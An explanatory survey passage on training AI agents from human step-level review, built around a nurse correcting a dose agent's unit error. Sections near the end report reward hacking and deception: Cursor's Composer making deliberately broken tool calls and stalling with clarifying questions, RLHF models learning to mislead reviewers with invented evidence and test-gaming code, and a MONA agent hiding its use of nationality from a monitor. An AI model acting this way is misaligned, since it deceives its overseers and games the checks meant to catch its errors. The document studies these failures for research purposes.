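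### Labels given after seeing a machine's verdict

Many annotators now start from a model's judgement, because correcting a label is faster than producing one. To measure how this affects people's answers, Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators judge each run without seeing the automatic grader's opinion. The annotators then saw its verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed.

After seeing the automated grader's verdict, annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements about whether a run had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. Their agreement with the grader rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. Rosset and colleagues attribute the changes to failures that the annotators had missed and the grader had caught, which is plausible because a decisive detail may appear in only one of many screenshots.

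Deference to the machine could produce the same pattern. People who have just read a confident explanation may accept it without looking again, and "do you agree?" is easier to answer than "did this succeed?". Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by showing annotators some verdicts known to be wrong. If annotators changed their answers about as often for false verdicts as for true ones, the second set of labels would mostly repeat the machine's verdicts.

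The two-stage design at least keeps both sets of answers. A dataset with only the second answers would seem to show strong independent support for the grader. The experts who reviewed the AI-scientist traces were judging Claude Sonnet 4.5's existing labels, so their 95.7% agreement with the model does not show how they would have labelled the traces themselves.

### Why a clicked approval is a weaker label

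Approvals from everyday use can provide training data with no extra labelling work. None of these projects compared them with deliberate labels for the same steps, but deliberate labels are given under conditions more favourable to accuracy. A PRM800K labeller knew the right answer, had passed a test and could expect hidden questions, whereas the nurse at a checkpoint doesn't know the right dose, has other patients and can clear the request with one click.

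A reviewer decides whether the agent may continue, so she may approve a pointless but harmless step that a labeller would mark as neutral. If she is unsure and approves anyway, the record will look the same as if she had checked every figure. Steps that the software lets through without asking her get no verdict, and developers would be wrong to count them as approved.

An inattentive reviewer's approval adds little evidence that a step is right. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 1% of the right steps. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of the wrong ones, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, the reviewer approves about 43 wrong steps and 940 right ones. The approved steps are then 4.4% wrong, compared with 5% before review. A careful reviewer who caught 90% of the wrong steps would leave 5 among about 945 approved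 steps, or 0.5%. Every remaining step in both datasets would have a human approval, but the approvals would add much evidence of correctness only in the second.

Edits are better evidence of attention than approvals are. To replace 44 kg with 20 kg, the nurse has to notice the unit and convert it, and her entry can be checked against step 1. Her correction could still be wrong, but it is unlikely to be a reflex. Developers could use live edits as labels more readily than live approvals, although a dataset of edits alone would contain few examples of steps that people had checked and found correct.

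One way to measure the quality of live approvals is to plant errors. The clinic could occasionally insert a request with a known mistake, such as a weight in the wrong unit, and keep it out of the real record whatever the nurse decided. The share of these requests she rejected would estimate her catch rate, and the share of known-correct requests she rejected would estimate her false-rejection rate. The clinic could then give the same requests to annotators with more time and compare the results.

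Such a test needs many planted errors to give a precise result. If the nurse stopped 18 out of 30, her estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. With 300 planted errors, the margin would shrink to about 6 points, but so many false requests could tire her or make her unusually suspicious. The errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, because an obvious error, such as a dose of 44,000 mg, would make her look more careful than she is.

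Second reviews use the agent's real errors instead. Another nurse examines a random sample of the same steps, with more time and without seeing the first nurse's verdicts. Suppose the first nurse found 12 errors in the sample, the second found 20, and 8 were found by both. The first nurse caught 8 of the 20 errors that the second found, so if they worked independently, her catch rate is about 40%. Since she found 12 errors, this suggests a total of about 12 / 0.4 = 30. Together the nurses found 24, so about 6 errors in the sample would still be labeled "right".

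This estimate undercounts missed errors when both people miss the same kinds. If neither nurse thinks to check units, both will approve 44 kg, and the estimate of six missed errors will not include that mistake. Planting a few unit errors would reveal the shared weakness, but only if the person planting them thought to include that kind of error.

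## How reviewed steps are used to improve the agent

When the nurse changes 44 kg to 20 kg, she protects one child, but the agent may still confuse pounds and kilograms for the next child because its model has not changed. To prevent that, developers can use her correction to train a second model that scores steps, to train the agent's own model, or to rewrite the agent's instructions.

### Three ways to train on one correction

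A process reward model reads the trace up to a given step and outputs r, its estimate of the probability that the step is right. Zheng and colleagues give the usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce, as

L = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Here y is 1 for a step labelled right and 0 for a step labelled wrong, and log is the natural logarithm. The nurse's edit sets y to 0 for "44 kg". If the model gives that step a 0.90 probability of being right, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.3. The loss falls to about 0.36 at a probability of 0.30, so training lowers the score of this step and similar ones. This works with an ordinary language model, and Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict the label as a single token after each step.

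To compare whole traces, developers combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them to estimate the probability that every step is right. Suppose the reward model scores the five steps of the dose trace at 0.98, 0.30, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96. The product is 0.26. If the corrected step 2 scores 0.97, the product rises to 0.84, and a system choosing between the two traces would pick the corrected one. The high scores at steps 4 and 5 assume labels that judge only whether a step follows from the earlier ones. A product slightly favours short solutions, since five steps at 0.97 give 0.86 and twenty give 0.54. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference, solving 77.6% of MATH problems compared with 78.2% for the product.

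Imitation trains the agent itself. Each training example is everything the agent had read before the step, here step 2, including "44 lb", followed by the corrected step. The loss is −log π(a⁺ | s), where s is what the agent had read, a⁺ is the corrected step and π is the probability the agent gives to a step. The loss is 1.2 if the agent gives "20 kg" a probability of 0.30, and 0.11 if it gives it 0.90. The loss doesn't include the rejected "44 kg", which becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible steps must add up to 1.

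Preference training uses both steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs the corrected step a⁺ with the rejected step a⁻ from the same point in the task:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(a⁺ | s) / π(a⁻ | s) ) − log( π₀(a⁺ | s) / π₀(a⁻ | s) ) ] )

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the agent from before preference training, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change from the frozen copy affects the loss. Suppose the frozen copy gives 44 kg a probability of 0.60 and 20 kg a probability of 0.30. At the start of training the agent matches the frozen copy, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

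The loss would fall by the same amount if the agent gave 20 kg a probability of 0.20 and 44 kg a probability of 0.10, because it depends only on the ratio. That agent would do something else 70% of the time. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) guard against this by adding the imitation loss to the DPO loss, which keeps the right action from becoming less likely. They also write both actions in the same format, because the agent might otherwise learn to copy how the nurse types a weight instead of which weight she chose.

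In Chen and Yuille's experiments, the preferred actions came from recorded expert runs and the rejected ones from the agent, so nobody labelled individual steps. At each point the agent proposed four actions, and the software rejected the most likely one that differed from the expert's. On a simulated retail help desk, a small model succeeded 21.7% of the time after plain imitation and 41.4% with this method. Some of that gain may come from the varied formats used in training with this method but not with plain imitation. The method also counts any different action as wrong, even when it would have worked as well. A nurse's rejection avoids this problem because she has judged that particular step.

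### What step scores have achieved

The 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues reported in 2023 came from using a process reward model trained on human labels to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. They also tested the model on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that were too recent to be in its training text, choosing among 100 solutions to each. The process reward model picked a right solution 72.9% of the time and the outcome reward model 63.8%. Taking the most common answer gave 61.3%, only 2.5 points below the outcome reward model. On the hardest questions, from mathematics competitions, the process reward model beat the outcome reward model by only about three problems out of 84.

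On the easiest MATH problems, the outcome reward model's choices got slightly worse as the number of candidate solutions grew, because a larger pool held more wrong solutions that happened to score well. The process reward model did not show this decline on the same pool, though it also accepted some wrong steps. In one problem, Alice moves a ball into Bob's bag and Bob moves one back. The process reward model accepted a step that counted five ways for the colours to end up as they began. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice chose when he picks one to return.

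Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions. Reward models can also guide reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward than expected. Chen and colleagues used GUI-Shepherd, the reward model they trained on human labels of phone actions, for both purposes.

On AndroidWorld, a test of 116 phone tasks, the agent succeeded 32.8% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 40.5% when GUI-Shepherd scored every action, and to 37.0% when the agent was rewarded only for the final result. The difference is four tasks, so it is weak evidence that step scores are better. With no change to the agent, having GUI-Shepherd choose among several proposed actions at each step raised the success rate to 37.9%.

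Chen and colleagues also compared human labels with GPT-4o's. A reward model trained on human labels judged 94.9% of actions correctly, compared with 89.7% for one trained on GPT-4o's better set of labels. When these models chose the agent's actions, the agent succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the human-label model and 34.4% with the GPT-4o-label model, a difference of two tasks.

Another of their tests raises doubts about how much a separate reward model adds. When GUI-Shepherd chose among three candidates for a single action, the type of action was right 81.1% of the time, up from 77.4% without any choosing. When the agent ranked the candidates by its own confidence, the figure was 80.8%. Chen and colleagues describe GUI-Shepherd's gain as substantially larger than the agent's, but the difference here is 0.3 points.

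### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

An agent trained only on perfect dose calculations learns how to continue from the correct weight of 20 kg, but not what to do after it has mistakenly recorded 44 kg. It also gets as much practice at multiplication, which it always does correctly, as at the conversion it tends to skip. This is the argument behind DAgger, a robotics method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner itself has reached. The nurse's correction is useful for the same reason, since it applies where the agent actually goes wrong.

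*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches in language-model agents. Four models of different sizes worked as agents on two tests: an airline and retail help desk, and WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to buy an item that fits a description. The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, also served as the expert. It produced runs for the three smaller agents to imitate, and it judged every action in all four agents' runs, including its own.

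On WebShop, imitating the expert's runs made the three smaller agents worse. Their success rates fell from between 24.3% and 43.1% to between 15.0% and 19.1%, although the expert scored 53.1%. They tended to keep searching until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. Training them on their own corrected mistakes raised their success rates to between 58.9% and 65.3%. But imitation worked on the help desk, where it slightly outperformed training on mistakes for two of the three agents. Combining the two methods worked better still for those two agents. Demonstrations can therefore teach things that corrections miss, and the right balance depends on the task.

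The study's main question was whether an explanation of a mistake teaches more than the right action does. For each wrong action, Gemma wrote a critique and a corrected action. The table illustrates each kind of training with the dose example and gives its average success rate across the eight combinations of model and test.

| What the agent reads in training | What it learns to write | Average success |
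|---|---|---|
| (No training) | | 42.8% |
| The task up to step 1 | "Record 20 kg" | 51.2% |
| Also its own "44 kg" and a notice that this was wrong | "Record 20 kg" | 52.5% |
| The same | "The 44 is in pounds" | 57.4% |
| The same | The explanation, then "Record 20 kg" | 59.5% |

In all eight cases, agents trained only to explain their mistakes did better than agents trained only to correct them. After training, the agents worked alone and weren't asked for explanations, so learning to write critiques had improved their actions. The size of the gain is less certain. Adding critiques to corrections improved results by an average of 8.4 points over corrections alone, but the average falls to 5.6 without one small model that gained 27 points on WebShop.

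This suggests that in human review, the reason field in the nurse's record may be more useful than the corrected weight. However, no people took part, and Gemma saw the reference actions and the grading criteria, which a nurse at a checkpoint would not have. Without them, the help-desk scores of the three smaller agents fell by 7.5 points on average. This fits the evidence that reviewers help most when they know something the agent does not. When Gemma had the reference actions and criteria, it could even improve by criticising its own runs.

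DAgger repeats the cycle of review and retraining because a retrained agent makes new mistakes. A second round of critiques raised success on WebShop by 5.3 points on average. On the help desk, two of the four models improved and two got worse.

### Learning from users of coding tools

Paid labellers are not the only source of verdicts. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on its users' decisions. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simple example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

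0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

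*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often.

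Training also produced reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. A dose agent rewarded for orders that nurses do not reject could likewise learn to ask a question before every difficult order.

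Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. This is true of faults that users notice, but if a user accepts a function and never finds its hidden defect, the agent is rewarded as if the code were good. Code that users keep for weeks is better evidence of quality than the keypress that accepted it, though an unnoticed error, such as a wrong weight in a patient's record, could also last for weeks.

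### Improving the agent without training it

Developers can use the nurse's correction without training any model. They could add "this clinic's scales read in pounds" to the agent's instructions, or save the corrected plan, with its conversion step, for the next dose task. They could also record the mistake in a file that the agent reads before it starts, as the makers of the chip-verification system Saarthi do. Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, Reflexion, which keeps written feedback in memory for later attempts.

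Such a change takes effect on the next task, and people can read it and delete it. It is also the right way to give the agent facts that are true only locally. If developers trained the agent to convert every weight from pounds, it would record a 20 kg child as 9 kg in a clinic whose scales show kilograms.

A stored rule has weaknesses too. The agent may not follow it, especially when it is one of many rules in a long context. A rule about pounds will not help when the agent confuses milligrams with micrograms, whereas training on many unit errors might. A wrong rule also does more damage than a wrong verdict, because a nurse who mistakenly multiplies by 2.2 affects one order, while an instruction to do so affects every order until someone removes it. A second person should therefore check a correction before it becomes a standing rule.

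### Automatic labels and checkable rewards

Human step labels are expensive because every solution contains several steps. Zheng and colleagues report averages of 7.1 and 13.4 steps per solution in two test sets for process reward models. Developers have therefore looked for ways to produce the labels automatically.

One method runs the agent many times from each point in a trace and counts how often it reaches the right answer. For example, the dose agent might reach 300 mg in 14 of 20 runs that start after step 1, but in only 1 of 20 that start after step 2, which gives "44 kg". The drop places the error at step 2 without anyone having to read the trace. Zheng and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, which repeatedly divides a solution to find its first error with fewer runs. Other systems label steps by checking formal proofs with software or by running the code.

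Counting successful runs measures how likely the agent is to succeed after a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. The correct dose rule at step 3 would score poorly because the wrong weight is still in the trace. The incorrect "44 kg" would score well if the agent usually noticed its unit error later. The method also requires the correct answer, here 300 mg, which limits it to tasks whose answers software can check.

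When software can check the agent's answer, for example by running tests on its code, developers can also reward correct results instead of using step labels. Zheng and colleagues think rewards based on a known right answer are the hardest to exploit. They also cite work suggesting that models trained this way learn to judge their own steps without step labels.

Step scores can be easier to exploit, depending on how developers combine them. In the dose example, the scores add up to 4.16 for the wrong trace and 4.83 for the corrected one. If the agent added one more harmless sentence scoring 0.99 to the wrong trace, that trace's total would rise to 5.15, higher than the corrected trace's. Zheng and colleagues cite a method called PURE that addresses this by using the lowest step score, which would stay at 0.30 however many harmless sentences the agent added.

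Automatic methods now do much of the step labelling in mathematics and code, but people still label steps where automatic labels are missing or unreliable, as they did for GUI-Shepherd. In other projects that Zheng and colleagues survey, people write a small initial set of examples for software to expand, or label only the steps the automatic system is uncertain about. One medical project expanded a set of about 8,000 human-curated examples. People also check samples of automatic labels and build the test sets used to evaluate reward models.

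### When training rewards what looks right

The main objection to training on approval is that reviewers can approve incorrect steps and reject correct ones. If they regularly miss a kind of error, training does not discourage that error and may teach the agent to make it harder to see.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models from 2023. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Forty-five people judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

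| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of people's judgements on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A model of users' general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple software tests, imitating how people check | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

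After training, reviewers approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were barely more often correct. On the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that reviewers caught fell from over half to about a third or less. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests its reviewers tended to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier model's program, also wrong, had passed 58.3%.

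Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The study tested whole answers under short time limits, so it does not show how much worse reviewers would become at judging single steps. The reward in the programming task also only imitated human judgement.

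The same incentive can arise at a checkpoint. Suppose nurses approve 98% of correct steps, however the agent words them. They approve 60% of wrong steps when the agent states them flatly, but only 10% when it adds "unit not confirmed". If a tenth of the steps are wrong and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each approval, its average reward per step is 0.942 with flat wording and 0.892 with the caveat. Training would therefore favour flat wording, even though nurses would approve six times as many wrong steps.

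Training on results can also make written reasoning misleading. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would raise the agent's reward, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent never triggered the monitor but still used nationality, which it conveyed through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with suspicion, so a reviewer approving each sentence would have found no mention of nationality.

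When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, the agent still hid it. The experiment therefore does not support blaming the penalty for the hiding. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality. The reward for good loan decisions was enough to make the summaries carry hidden information.

### The case for approving single steps

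Farquhar and colleagues propose a way of training that makes approval of single steps more useful. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An early action can therefore pay off by making a later check easier to pass. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) gives each action credit only for

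rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

Suppose the dose agent has to write a safety check at one step and draft an order that passes it at a later step. "The dose must be above zero" is a correct check, but it would allow a dose of 660 mg. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the agent for writing this check, because almost any order would pass it. Under MONA, the agent's later success adds nothing to the reward for writing the check.

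In one experiment, a programming agent wrote tests and then code that had to pass them, while a language model rated the tests for correctness but not coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA and the same ratings, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote code that did better on a separate, thorough set. In a loan task, the MONA agent's decisions were about as good as possible without using nationality.

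The ordinary agents also received step scores, so the scores alone did not prevent the problem. Training prevented it by not passing later rewards back to earlier steps. GUI-Shepherd's training does pass them back, so an early phone action can earn credit for the scores of later ones.

MONA also conflicts with automatic methods that label a step by counting how many runs succeed after it. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a run turned out after each action, with a frozen model finishing the task, the agent again made hidden use of nationality. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on its observed results. This gives human judgement a role that checkable answers cannot fill.

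That role depends on the overseer's judgement being sound. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step schemes, but not for a single action that looks right and is wrong. If a nurse approves "44 kg", the agent earns a full reward for the mistake. The problem Wen and colleagues found could therefore also arise under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

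MONA can also limit the agent's ability, because the agent cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, once made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that training with MONA could have produced that move, so they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, and the approval came from models and programmed scores, so nobody has shown that human approvals would work as well.

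*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the third MONA test, a simple grid world in which the agent can block a camera to collect extra reward. An agent trained with a learned model of approval was still poorly optimised when training ended. Longer training might restore its ability or bring back the reward hacking. The paper suggests using approval informed by clinicians in medicine, but warns that such approval is hard to construct because a patient's condition has so many aspects.
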